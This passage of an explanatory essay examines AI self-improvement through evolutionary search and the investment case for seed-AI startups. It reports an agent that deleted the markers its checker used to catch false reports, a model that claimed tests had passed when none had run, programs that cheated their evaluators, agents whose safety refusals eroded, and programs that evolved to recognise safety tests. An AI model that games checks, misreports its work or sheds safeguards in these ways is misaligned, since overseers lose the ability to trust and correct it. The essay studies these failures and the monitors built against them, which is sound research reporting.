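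The threshold is uncertain too. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training on text, and Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate of tenfold for the whole process. Using the tenfold figure in the same formula, with research effort still tripling every year, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the estimate of 9 per cent. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would mean a lower return on research and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation shows what the laboratories need to measure, but its inputs are too uncertain for a firm verdict.

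Crossing the threshold might also bring only a temporary burst of progress. Suppose training a model involves two procedures that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that procedure ends up needing no computing power, the total falls by only half, and then the gains stop. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a kernel that runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Some new methods work well only in larger training runs, so a laboratory with a fixed number of computers might be unable to use the ones it discovers.

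Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making models run more efficiently, and less with designing new architectures. Evolutionary search already handles the first kind of problem well. If they are right, AI could improve rapidly at programming, mathematics and its own optimisation, but slowly at work that has no reliable evaluator.

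## What dangers come from improving an AI by search?

An AI that improves itself faster than people can check it could be dangerous, whatever method it uses. Search adds dangers that exist even when improvement is slow. It keeps whatever scores well, including programs that cheat the evaluator, and it can lose safeguards that the evaluator doesn't measure. Researchers have seen cheating in many searches and a loss of safeguards in several experiments, while the danger from speed is still mostly a prediction.

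### Less time to test

Suppose a laboratory needs three months to test each version for safety. In the earlier example of accelerating growth, the software's first doubling takes 12 months, so there is plenty of time for a test. The eleventh doubling takes only three months. After that, the software more than doubles during each test, so the results apply to a version that is already out of date. The laboratory could wait for the results before continuing, but it might then fall behind a rival that didn't wait.

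Acceleration also makes a head start more valuable. A three-month lead over the nearest rival means software about 19 per cent better if quality doubles every year, and twice as good if it doubles every three months. This might be enough for one developer, or one AI, to pull away from everyone else, but rivals might keep up by copying methods or buying more computers.

Both dangers depend on growth accelerating, and the estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold for that.

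### Programs that cheat the evaluator

People who evolve programs have long known that a search may find a way to score well without doing the task. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of surprising results, many of this kind. In one, GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolution, had to make a program's output match correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. The test gave full marks when it had nothing to compare, so that candidate and all its peers got perfect scores. The collection can't show how common such cheating is, because its editors chose the best stories.

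The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own scaffolds, produced a more worrying case. Its base model sometimes reported using a tool when it had not. In one example, it wrote a command to run some tests and then a report that all six had passed, but no tests had been run. Zhang and colleagues had the system try to fix this problem.

The scaffold recorded every real use of a tool with special markers. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool's output. Zhang's team scored each agent on three programming tasks. On each task, an agent earned one point for making no false reports, and a second if it also used tools every time the scaffold called the model.

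In 150 rounds, one line of agents reached an average score of 1.67 out of 2.0 without cheating, partly by deleting reports of tool use that had never happened. Another agent reached a perfect score after only two changes. It had removed the code that recorded the markers the checker used to detect false reports, so the model could go on making them undetected. The agents had been instructed not to change the markers.

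A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, so the gaming may not have been deliberate. Either way, a search that goes by the score alone would favour this agent over the honest one. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that gaming was more frequent when they left it visible.

Searches that evolve other programs have the same problem:

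- In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), programs had to share work evenly among the "experts", or specialised parts, of a large model. One scored well by giving 97 per cent of the experts no weight at all.
- In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), programs had to choose which parts of a text a language model should keep in a limited memory. Two of them kept everything, because the evaluator never checked the limit.
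- An AlphaEvolve user quoted in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* described a program that created a new kind of list and changed the meaning of its "length".

Once a cheat gets a high score, selection spreads it. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) examined the evaluators for five tasks and found that three of them accepted programs that skip most of the work. In the worst run on one task, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit. On another task, programs planned cheap routes for sending data through a network, but the simulator took its prices from each program's own answer. Rerunning the test gave the same wrong result, and only a comparison with the real network exposed the error.

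Gradient-based training has the same problem. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a model being trained with rewards to do machine-learning work. On difficult tasks, it sometimes shuffled the sample answer file and submitted it. The danger therefore comes from optimising against a faulty score, whether by evolutionary search or by another method.

Most of these cheats only wasted computing time. They would matter more in a seed AI, where a version selected because it cheated would also write the next version.

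### Designs nobody planned

Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce internal logic too complicated for people to understand. This has not been much of a problem so far, because scaffolds are ordinary code, which people can read. But a person can read a design and still fail to foresee what it will do.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran an automated search for a better way to organise a language model's work on programming problems. After 20 rounds, the best design had the model make three separate attempts and then choose among them. Nothing about this method looks dangerous, and the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine had adopted much the same one.

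Shao's team then tested the design on requests for harmful code. The original design had refused 36.3 per cent of them, and the new one refused only 5.6 per cent. The step that chose among the attempts favoured detailed answers, which tended to be more harmful. In one case, it selected a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages.

Selecting among three attempts may explain much of the fall. If each attempt independently had a 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8 per cent of the time, so choosing any answer over a refusal would remove most refusals. However, three attempts at the same request are not really independent.

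Agents that write their own tools can also create security risks when they reuse those tools later. Shao and colleagues tested agents built on eight language models on 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and encouraged the agent to write a reusable tool, such as one for unpacking archive files. The second used the tool where security mattered, for instance on an archive designed to overwrite a system file. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5 per cent of the second tasks. The failures included writing insecure tools and using sound tools without the necessary checks.

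### Safeguards that disappear

A safeguard usually makes an AI slower or less likely to finish a task, as when it asks for confirmation or refuses a request. If the evaluator counts only finished tasks, a version that has lost the safeguard will score at least as well as its parent. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, argues that evolution therefore removes safety measures along with other overhead. It gives the hypothetical example of a 1 per cent loss per generation, which would be too small for most monitoring to notice but would compound to about 40 per cent after 50 generations.

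Shao and colleagues measured a much faster loss in a coding agent that saved lessons from its earlier work. The agent worked through ordinary programming problems for three rounds, with its model's weights unchanged. Before these rounds, it refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. Afterwards, with the saved lessons in its instructions, it refused 54.4 per cent, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

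A single event can be enough to make an agent unsafe. In a simulation of customer service, another agent behaved safely for more than 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed.

One possible explanation is that long instructions distract a model from its safety training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this by letting agents built on seven language models collect experience from harmless tasks only, then giving them harmful requests. All seven became more likely to comply on all three benchmarks. On harmful requests for web-browsing agents, GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 37 to 50 per cent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 17 to 23 per cent.

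In a second version of the experiment, where the agents kept adding to their memories, GPT-4o reached 51 per cent. When Zhao's team replaced the remembered experience with equally long general instructions, the rate was only 38 per cent. So the higher rate came from the content of the experience, which consisted of examples of completing tasks and seems to have made the agents more inclined to act.

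*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal-assistant agents that could update themselves with otherwise identical agents that could not. The updates raised the share of completed tasks from 35.7 to 47.2 per cent. The self-updating agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the others failed none, but this contrast is misleading by itself because the experiment searched for tests that the unchanged agents would pass. Across all the tests tried during the search, the self-updating agents failed 32 per cent and the unchanged agents 24 per cent. This is a fairer estimate, though the search for failures may have influenced it too.

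Safety may not decline at a steady rate. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) followed models from three families through 500 steps of self-improvement. The models refused 96 to 99 per cent of harmful requests at the start and about 70 to 75 per cent at the end. Most of the loss came in the first 200 steps, and the rates then levelled off. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar levelling off, but safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

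Many of these agents changed by saving lessons rather than by breeding from the highest scorers. The experiments therefore show that self-modification can weaken safeguards, but they provide less evidence of how much selection adds to this effect. Shao and colleagues found that training on self-generated data also reduced safety in every model they tested, even when the data contained nothing harmful. This matters for a seed AI that retrains its own base model.

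Yudkowsky's more basic worry was that he saw no way to place a system that improves without thinking "within the human moral frame of reference". Today's searches differ somewhat from what he feared, because the changes are proposed by a language model that has learned from human writing and can read a rule. But the agent that removed the markers did so despite a rule against it, and the selection step still responds only to the score.

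### Lineages, inspectors and safety tests

Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and archived every change. Anyone who suspects an agent can trace its ancestors to find the edit responsible, as the researchers did with the missing markers, and then return to an earlier version. But someone has to suspect the agent first and have time to read the code. Human review is already the bottleneck at Anthropic, so a faster search would probably leave more changes unread.

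Another defence is to make safety part of the score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that self-improvement could then make agents safer and easier to understand. Their experiment on false reports, a small test of this idea, produced both a partly successful safeguard and a cheat that scored higher.

Even very simple programs can evolve to pass a safety test without becoming safe. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria tried to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The speeds eventually rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying in response.

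Ofria then made the test inputs look like those of the normal environment. The programs began to randomly skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each lineage and removing any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Selection alone had produced programs that could pass two versions of the test, though none of them could plan or deceive.

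A more flexible check is to have a language model read each candidate. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system where a second agent looks for cheating and bars any candidate that cheats from becoming a parent. The developers of Frontis-MA1 used a similar judge, which penalised cheating before the program ran. AlphaEvolve's users used an agent to criticise their evaluators in advance. It caught many common loopholes, but cheating still often appeared during the search.

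Inspection works less well when a search makes many attempts. If an inspector misses 5 per cent of cheating programs and the search produces 100 of them, about five will get through. The search will build on those five if they score well, so later cheats may be the kind that the inspector tends to miss. Developers can measure this effect by keeping some safety tests out of the selection process. But if they discard every version that fails those tests and continue the search, the tests become part of selection too.

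Limiting what a search can change also helps. *Let the Barbarians In* reports less cheating when the model edits marked passages than when it rewrites whole files.

Attempts to restore agents' lost safeguards have only partly worked. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its saved lessons as references rather than rules, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4. Zhao and colleagues found that remembered examples of refusing harmful requests made agents safer, but also made them refuse harmless requests.

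Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning before the model acts. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst with agents that had written their own tools, stopping only 54.8 per cent of their harmful outputs, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool. One agent, for example, had written a tool that hid private details only if the user asked it to.

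### Clune's reasons for building it anyway

Jeff Clune helped create the Darwin Gödel Machine and collect the stories of cheating programs, and he co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to work on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he says that he takes the dangers extremely seriously and has lost sleep over them, and he gives three reasons for continuing.

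He expects the benefits to outweigh the risks, because superintelligent AI could cure diseases, end shortages and reduce environmental damage. He may be right, but he doesn't estimate the benefits or the risks. The comparison also depends on whether people can keep such an AI under control, which is the point in dispute.

Clune also thinks that self-improving AI is inevitable, so people who care about safety should be among those building it. But even if it is inevitable, the date may matter. If safety research needs another ten years, a new company that makes self-improving AI arrive sooner could do harm despite its good intentions. The argument is more convincing if others would build it just as soon without him.

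His remaining reason is that the same methods can make AI safer. He and his colleagues have used automated search to find prompts that make models misbehave, so that developers can fix the weaknesses. A search that is good at finding loopholes can help developers in this way, but it doesn't ensure that they will find the important ones before a self-improving system does.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

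In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

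Outside evaluators could find problems that a company has missed or would prefer not to report, but they don't slow development by themselves. A slower pace would give them more time to test each version. It would do less about the dangers of search, because a search with a faulty scoring method favors versions that exploit the flaws, however slowly it runs. The extra time would reduce those dangers only if developers used it to improve their scoring methods and check whether new versions had lost safeguards.

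Others rejected a general slowdown. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a slowdown, noting that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On this view, each company can decide when a model is ready. That works if the company bears most of the risk of misjudging it, but a self-improving system that escaped control would harm many other people.

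Clune's reasons also count against a slowdown. If advanced AI could cure diseases, each year of delay would mean more deaths. And if someone is going to build it anyway, a careful developer that slows down alone may only give the lead to a less careful one. The second reason is a serious objection to slowing down alone, especially when the lead is small. It has less force against an agreement that covers all the leading developers, if each can check that the others are complying.

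## Why would investors refuse to fund a seed AI, and why did some pay in 2026?

Investors have good reason to refuse to fund a seed AI, because it may produce nothing to sell until it works and nobody can measure the chance that it will. Yet in 2026 investors put about $2 billion into three young companies that want AI to improve AI. These companies met some of the objections by planning to share or sell results along the way, unlike the secretive project that the objections were mostly about.

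### Hanson's imaginary company

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments about how suddenly AI could overtake people. It opens with "Fund UberTool?", a November 2008 blog post in which Hanson asks readers to imagine that they are venture capitalists. An imaginary company, UberTool Corp, has found a set of tools that help to improve one another, and it wants millions of dollars to push them through many rounds of improvement. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements for its own developers until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

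Tools that improve other tools are common. A more accurate lathe, for example, can cut better parts for the next lathe. Hanson thought that bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. With so much to gain, even a tiny chance of success might justify investing in UberTool, but Hanson asked what could convince an investor that the company had that chance.

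Yudkowsky answered that its invention would have to be about as important as animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and he thought farming set the standard too low. He would also distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows and return on investment, because people who really believed in such a project would not behave that way. An honest founder who presented the business plan most investors expect would therefore put off the people who take the idea most seriously.

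### Engelbart's tools

Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, the person he knew of who had come closest to trying UberTool's plan. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Six years later, his team showed the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart had understood the power of computers very early and had a skilled team, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools.

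Hanson doubted that a few more big ideas, or even a trip through time to see modern software, would have saved the project. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up as a large community makes and uses the tools. A spreadsheet, for example, gets better as accountants complain about rounding and scientists ask for more rows. A company that keeps its tools secret can learn only from its own staff.

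A commenter in the discussion thread *A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson* argued that most firms keep the split between investing in productivity and investing in growth within a certain range. The commenter said UberTool spends far too much on productivity and is too small to do all the research it needs.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have outrun the world in this way, but for a different reason. Engelbart's tools helped with only a small part of the work. Cutting and pasting is much easier than retyping a page, but most of the labour of writing is thinking of good arguments and sentences. If Engelbart overestimated typing's share of the labour by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20 per cent would really be 2 per cent.

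The team also got nearly all of its progress from outside. Suppose a company produces 1 per cent of the progress it uses, and chipmakers, universities and other firms produce the rest. If the company makes its own research 50 per cent more productive, its total progress speeds up by only 0.5 per cent.

Yudkowsky thought that an AI could escape both limits by improving the thinking itself and taking over more and more of the work that outsiders do. This is a good reason not to treat Engelbart as a precedent for a finished seed AI. But an investor has to fund the years before it is finished, when the company looks a lot like Engelbart's. Today's self-rewriting agents improve their own tools, while other companies supply the base models and the chips.

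### Objections to funding any seed AI

Ben Goertzel, whose company Webmind tried to build a human-level AI, stated the most obvious objection in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001): "how are you going to make money while you're creating the damn thing?" Suppose a project costs $100 million a year and takes eight years. If the stock market crashes after four years and nobody will provide more money, investors have spent $400 million on a half-finished program that does nothing useful.

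Investors would also struggle to tell a slow success from a failure. No well-known critic seems to have made this objection, but it follows from the growth model. In the earlier examples with r at 1.2 and 0.8, both programs double in quality in the first year, then the first accelerates and the second slows down. After two years, the first is 4.5 times as good as at the start and the second is 3.7 times as good. After five years, the figures are 183 and 16. An investor who has to decide after two years must detect a difference of about a fifth using unreliable benchmarks. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to improve slowly at first, which would make an early decision even harder.

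Hanson was more concerned about leaks. He listed factors that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead, including leaked information and shared standards, which both keep the gap small. Early humans left chimpanzees far behind because chimpanzees could not copy the genes that improved human brains. Farming and industry spread partly by imitation, so whoever had them first gained a smaller advantage. Yudkowsky replied that people could not copy an AI's improvements to its own mind, since nobody can install a better cortex. Hanson then asked why other AIs could not copy those improvements.

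Recent experiments support Hanson on this point, at least for scaffolds. The scaffold that the Mendel Gödel Machine evolved with one base model also worked very well with a larger model from another developer. A rival that obtained such code could probably use it almost immediately.

Even a company that keeps its lead may not make its investors rich. Yudkowsky asked whether Einstein died with even 0.1 per cent of the value he had created. Carl Shulman described another problem in the same book. A firm could borrow money for an intelligence explosion by promising absurdly high interest, but if it succeeded, its lenders could no longer use the courts to make it pay and would have to trust its honour. Shareholders would presumably be in the same position, and might be unable to collect when their shares should be worth the most.

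The project could also harm people who own no part of it. The economist James Miller, writing about computer copies of human brains, expected governments to take huge chances with safety because each would badly want to win the race. Companies building a seed AI could do the same. But investors have less reason to refuse because of this danger than everyone else has to object, since a shareholder who puts in $10 million loses at most $10 million, even if the project does $10 billion of damage. The danger affects an investor's decision mainly if regulators or lawsuits might stop the company before it makes a profit, or if the investor cares about the victims.

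### What evolutionary search adds

Nobody seems to have published a classic version of the investor's objection to evolutionary search, but how the method works suggests further reasons for caution.

A company has to pay for every variant it tests, including the failures. If it tried to evolve whole base models by training 80 candidates from scratch at $10 million each, it would spend $800 million, and none might be better than the model it started with. Training a single model by gradient descent can also be very expensive, but the error usually falls throughout the run, so investors can see progress. An evolutionary search may show no progress for months if the score rises only when several changes are right at once.

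A search costs much less if it leaves the base model alone. ELITE's search for a better scaffold cost only $8. But investors are unlikely to value a company at billions of dollars for a search that anyone can repeat for $8. A more expensive search would give the company more protection from competitors, but it is harder to start.

If the resulting design is a neural network, the company may also be unable to explain to a customer when the network will fail. Programmers can read a scaffold, but they can also copy it easily. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine had learned to view part of a file and to make several attempts at a task. A competitor could build both features from that description without seeing the code.

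### How likely must success be?

In May 2026, investors valued a company called Recursive Superintelligence at $4.65 billion, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). Suppose that the company will be worth $5 trillion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The $5 trillion is only an assumption, meant to represent a company that dominates many industries. To break even on average, investors need a chance of success of:

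$4.65 billion / $5 trillion = 0.00093, or about 0.09 per cent

Venture capitalists want a profit as well as their money back. If they require a return of 25 per cent a year for eight years, each dollar has to become 1.25^8, or about 5.96 dollars. The chance of success then has to be about 0.55 per cent, or one in 180.

Later events could raise the chance of success that early investors need. A company that needs more computers will probably sell more shares to pay for them. If this halves the early investors' stake, the chance they need doubles to 1.1 per cent. If Shulman's worry is right and there is only an even chance that a successful company pays its shareholders, it doubles again to 2.2 per cent.

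These probabilities are so small that almost any exciting project might seem to deserve the money. Hanson criticised this kind of reasoning in another post from 2008, "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans". A hockey-stick forecast stays almost flat for a while and then shoots up. He imagines a company that has examined many models of demand for its product and found that demand explodes in some of them. The company argues that investing a million dollars is worthwhile even with only a 0.1 per cent chance of making billions.

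Hanson replied that very few million-dollar investments have ever made billions, so investors are right to be sceptical however many of the models allow explosive growth. Yudkowsky accepted that the vast majority of AIs would never take off, but noted that a few companies, such as Microsoft and Google, had created enormous demand. These examples don't contradict Hanson, who claimed only that a model which allows explosive growth is weak evidence that it will happen. This seems right for the growth equation too.

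Experience wouldn't help investors much either, because even 100 failures in a row would barely distinguish a reasonable bet from a terrible one. If 100 companies each have a 0.55 per cent chance of success, there is a 58 per cent chance that they all fail. If each company's chance is ten times smaller, that figure rises to 95 per cent.

Investors therefore have to judge a company by its milestones, and a milestone is informative only if companies that will fail rarely reach it. Suppose an investor gives a company a 0.2 per cent chance of success, which is too low to justify investing. If 90 per cent of future successes reach the milestone but only 10 per cent of future failures do, reaching it raises the chance to about 1.8 per cent, and the investor should invest. If 80 per cent of the failures also reach it, the chance rises only to 0.23 per cent.

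A higher score on a coding benchmark is probably a poor milestone, since almost any sensible change can improve a crude scaffold. Several successive versions of a system, each finding improvements faster than the last on the same budget, would be much more convincing.

### Donations and the internet boom

Investors' choices are weak evidence of whether a project will work. Yudkowsky gave the example of Warren Buffett, whose returns had outpaced the economy for too long to be explained by luck. Investors could have put hundreds of billions of dollars into his company once this was clear, but they didn't. They also sometimes fund projects that fail, such as Webmind.

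The organisation most closely associated with seed AI sought donations rather than investment. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It became a charity, and in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* Yudkowsky invited tax-deductible donations and listed seed AI among the subjects it was analysing. Donors don't expect a product or a share of the profits, so the financial objections hardly apply to them.

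The institute's larger grants came later and supported different work. By July 2022, it had received about $16 million from three philanthropic funders, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By then it had changed its name, and its mission was to develop formal tools to make AI systems safer and more reliable.

Webmind did attract investors, and Goertzel raised roughly $21 million from them privately in about three years. It aimed for human-level AI rather than a seed AI in particular, but it also had to pay for years of work, and it used evolutionary programming to form new concepts. Goertzel and five co-founders began in early 1998 with enough family money for a few months. They planned to support themselves by using parts of the unfinished program to predict the financial markets from the news.

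According to Goertzel, few of Webmind's early investors understood the software or how hard the task was. They invested because the founders seemed very clever and the internet boom was at its height. A partner in the first venture capital firm to invest called Webmind "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see". He told people they would be incredibly rich if it succeeded, and if it failed, they could talk about the interesting swindle they had been in on.

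The market predictor did well in tests, according to Goertzel, but it was almost impossible to sell because so many frauds had made similar claims. In 1999, the team believed that its AI was close to real intelligence, but then had to rewrite the core of the program. Near the end of 2000, the team again thought it was almost finished. In early 2001, all the parts worked together for the first time, but the program was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to start teaching it seriously.

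Webmind Inc. had planned to complete its AI in mid-2002 but closed on 2 April 2001. Getting all the parts to work together was an achievement, and very similar to one of the targets Yudkowsky set for a seed AI that year, but it did not show how far the program was from thinking. The stock market had crashed by the time the company closed, so its failure doesn't prove that its design could never have worked.

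Afterwards, Goertzel asked donors to pay for the general AI and investors to pay for a specific product. The Real AI Institute asked for $500,000 in donations to cover a small team's living expenses for a year while they worked on the program. In *Cognitive Bioscience* (Goertzel, 2001), he told potential investors about a new company that would use Webmind's technology to analyse gene and protein data.

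### Three companies in 2026

Twenty-five years later, investors were willing to pay for something much closer to the general project. The table shows what three companies had announced.

| | Recursive Superintelligence | Mirendil | Discovery Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of announcement | 13 May | 24 June | 2 December |
| Money raised | $650 million | $200 million | $1.2 billion |
| Valuation | $4.65 billion | $1 billion | Not in its announcement |
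| Lead investors | GV, Greycroft | Andreessen Horowitz, Kleiner Perkins | Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures |
| Product at the time | None | None | Early results, shared with a few companies |

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to cost no more than about £100 million, or roughly $3 billion in today's dollars. These three companies together raised about two thirds of that.

Recursive Superintelligence was four months old and had fewer than 30 employees when it announced its funding. Richard Socher, former chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, leads it, and Clune is one of his seven co-founders. According to The Next Web, the company planned to begin with a system as capable as "50,000 doctors" that would automate AI research. It also planned to launch an autonomous training system to the public in mid-2026. GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company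 Alphabet, describes the same goal as "50,000 PhDs", so "doctors" presumably means people with PhDs.

Two former Anthropic researchers founded Mirendil. *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026) explains that the large laboratories use AI to improve AI internally, but their terms of service forbid outsiders from doing the same. Mirendil wants to sell that ability. Its system would design experiments, evaluate models and run the next round of training. A university biology laboratory, for example, could use it to build a model for finding drug targets without hiring a machine-learning team.

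Jeff Dean, long one of Google's leading engineers, founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues in August. He wrote in *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) that the company had 43 people and wanted to solve important problems in machine learning, science and engineering. Its investors included Alphabet and more than 200 individuals, among them the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

### Why their investors paid

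Investors' pages about companies they have funded are partly advertisements, so they are better evidence of why the investors paid than of whether the companies will succeed. GV summarises its case for Recursive Superintelligence as "AI is code, and now AI can code", meaning that an AI that can program can work on its own code.

This is true of the scaffold and the software that trains a model, but less true of the model's weights. An AI can rewrite the training code in an afternoon, but someone still has to pay for a training run to find out whether the new code is better.

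Amplify Partners, another investor in Recursive Superintelligence, argues that AI research is the best science to automate first because the benefits compound. If a problem in biology or nuclear fusion needs a new algorithm, a system that is good at AI research can invent one quickly. Amplify also argues that agents trained only on tasks people have specified can't discover new knowledge. AlphaEvolve is a counterexample to the strongest form of this claim, since people wrote its evaluators, yet it found a new way to multiply matrices.

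Both investors see evolution as an advantage. Amplify writes that if the future of AI is evolutionary, it can't think of a better guide than Clune. GV says that four employees wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper with Clune. It also calls biology living proof of what is possible, because the human brain runs on only 20 watts. The brain shows that an efficient intelligence can exist, but not that a company can afford to find one. GV also says that the brain evolved over "millennia", which greatly understates how long evolution took.

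The founders' reputations probably mattered more than any theory. GV says that the most important companies are "human capital companies at their core". Investors valued Recursive Superintelligence at $4.65 billion when it had fewer than 30 employees, which is more than $155 million per employee. Webmind's investors also bet on clever people, but the new founders have much better records. One of them, Alexey Dosovitskiy, helped invent the Vision Transformer, which changed research on image recognition. Such a record is good evidence that they can do important AI research, but weak evidence that the returns on self-improvement are large enough for growth to accelerate.

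Some investors could also gain even if the plan fails. Recursive Superintelligence is spending part of its money on computing power, and its backers include Nvidia and AMD, which make the chips that provide it. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and has invested in Discovery Loop and, through GV, in Recursive Superintelligence, so it would benefit if any of the three succeeded. Hanson's list of factors includes such shared ownership, which makes companies mind less if a rival wins.

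Above all, investors can profit even if nobody ever builds a seed AI. An investor who wants 25 per cent a year and plans to sell after two years needs Recursive Superintelligence's expected value to reach about $7.3 billion by then. A 50 per cent chance of a $14.5 billion valuation would be enough, even if the shares were otherwise worthless. The valuation could rise because the next buyer is more optimistic or because the company builds something useful.

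Others may really expect self-improving AI to arrive soon. According to The Next Web, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave about a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to train a more powerful successor without human help will exist by the end of 2028. If he is right, and such a system is worth $5 trillion to the first company to build it, Recursive Superintelligence needs only about a 1 in 110 chance of being that company to reach the 0.55 per cent in the earlier example. But Anthropic would gain if people believed this forecast, and a system that trains one better successor might still be far from dominating most industries.

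### Which objections they answered

The companies have a better plan than UberTool for making money in the meantime. AI research already has customers, including laboratories that would pay for cheaper training or faster experiments. Mirendil plans to sell to them directly, and Discovery Loop has begun sharing early results with companies that might use them. Outside users would also provide some of the thousands of small insights that Hanson thought every tool needs. Still, planning to sell a product is much easier than making one, and Webmind had such plans too.

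They have done less to show that their systems are getting better at improving themselves. When Recursive Superintelligence launched in May, it had published no concrete technical results, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Its employees' earlier papers, such as the one on the Darwin Gödel Machine, are the best public evidence for its approach. But those results came from changing scaffolds, and the company aims to do much more than that.

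Dean reports that Discovery Loop has run more than 5,000 automated "improvement loops", in which agents try to improve the company's models and infrastructure. That is more than 50 a day over about three months. The count doesn't measure how often the agents succeeded, how large the gains were or whether later loops worked better than earlier ones.

Dean also says that, "based on various metrics" he doesn't name, his staff are at least ten times as productive per person as what they have seen elsewhere. Anthropic's staff had estimated only a fourfold gain, and even that was probably too high. A small team of exceptional engineers may well be ten times as productive as an average team in a large company, but not necessarily because of the AI.

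Recursive Superintelligence may find it especially hard to set a convincing milestone, because GV says the company's system learns to write its own benchmarks. This could help the system find weaknesses that people have missed, but investors need some other way to check that the tests aren't getting easier.

None of the companies has solved the problem of leaks, from which they have all benefited. Their founders learned much of what they know at Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, then left to compete with their former employers. Mirendil's founders spent barely a year at Anthropic. Employees of the new companies could do the same, and they could easily remember a good idea about how to run a self-improvement loop. Investors seem to have accepted this risk, perhaps because a company with a short lead can still be worth a lot of money.

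The objection that a seed AI could endanger other people is also mostly unanswered. GV praises Recursive Superintelligence's commitment to safety, and Clune has defended his decision to build such systems despite the risks. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit, which gives them more freedom to turn down a profitable but dangerous project. But this legal form doesn't specify which projects are too dangerous or compensate anyone if the directors judge wrongly.

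Evolutionary search is a more reasonable investment now than in Webmind's time, because language models propose much better changes and self-rewriting agents are now cheap to run. But training new base models is still expensive, and $650 million might pay for only a few large runs. A company with that budget will probably have to test its ideas on small models and hope they also work on large ones.

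### Selling the tools or keeping them

UberTool hides its best tools so that nobody else can catch up, whereas Mirendil wants to give other organisations abilities that the large laboratories keep to themselves. Mirendil's customers would make their own discoveries, which would spread the gains and reduce the company's chance of dominating most industries. An investor in Mirendil is mostly betting on a software business.

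Recursive Superintelligence is harder to classify. The Next Web describes the self-improvement loop as the company's product, which sounds more like UberTool. But the company also planned a public launch, and GV expects it to move on to new medicines, batteries and fusion energy once it has automated AI research. Discovery Loop has controlled its own infrastructure from the start and improves it automatically, but it too has brought in outside companies early. So the $2 billion does not show that investors would fund a company that intended to sell almost nothing until it could take over the economy.

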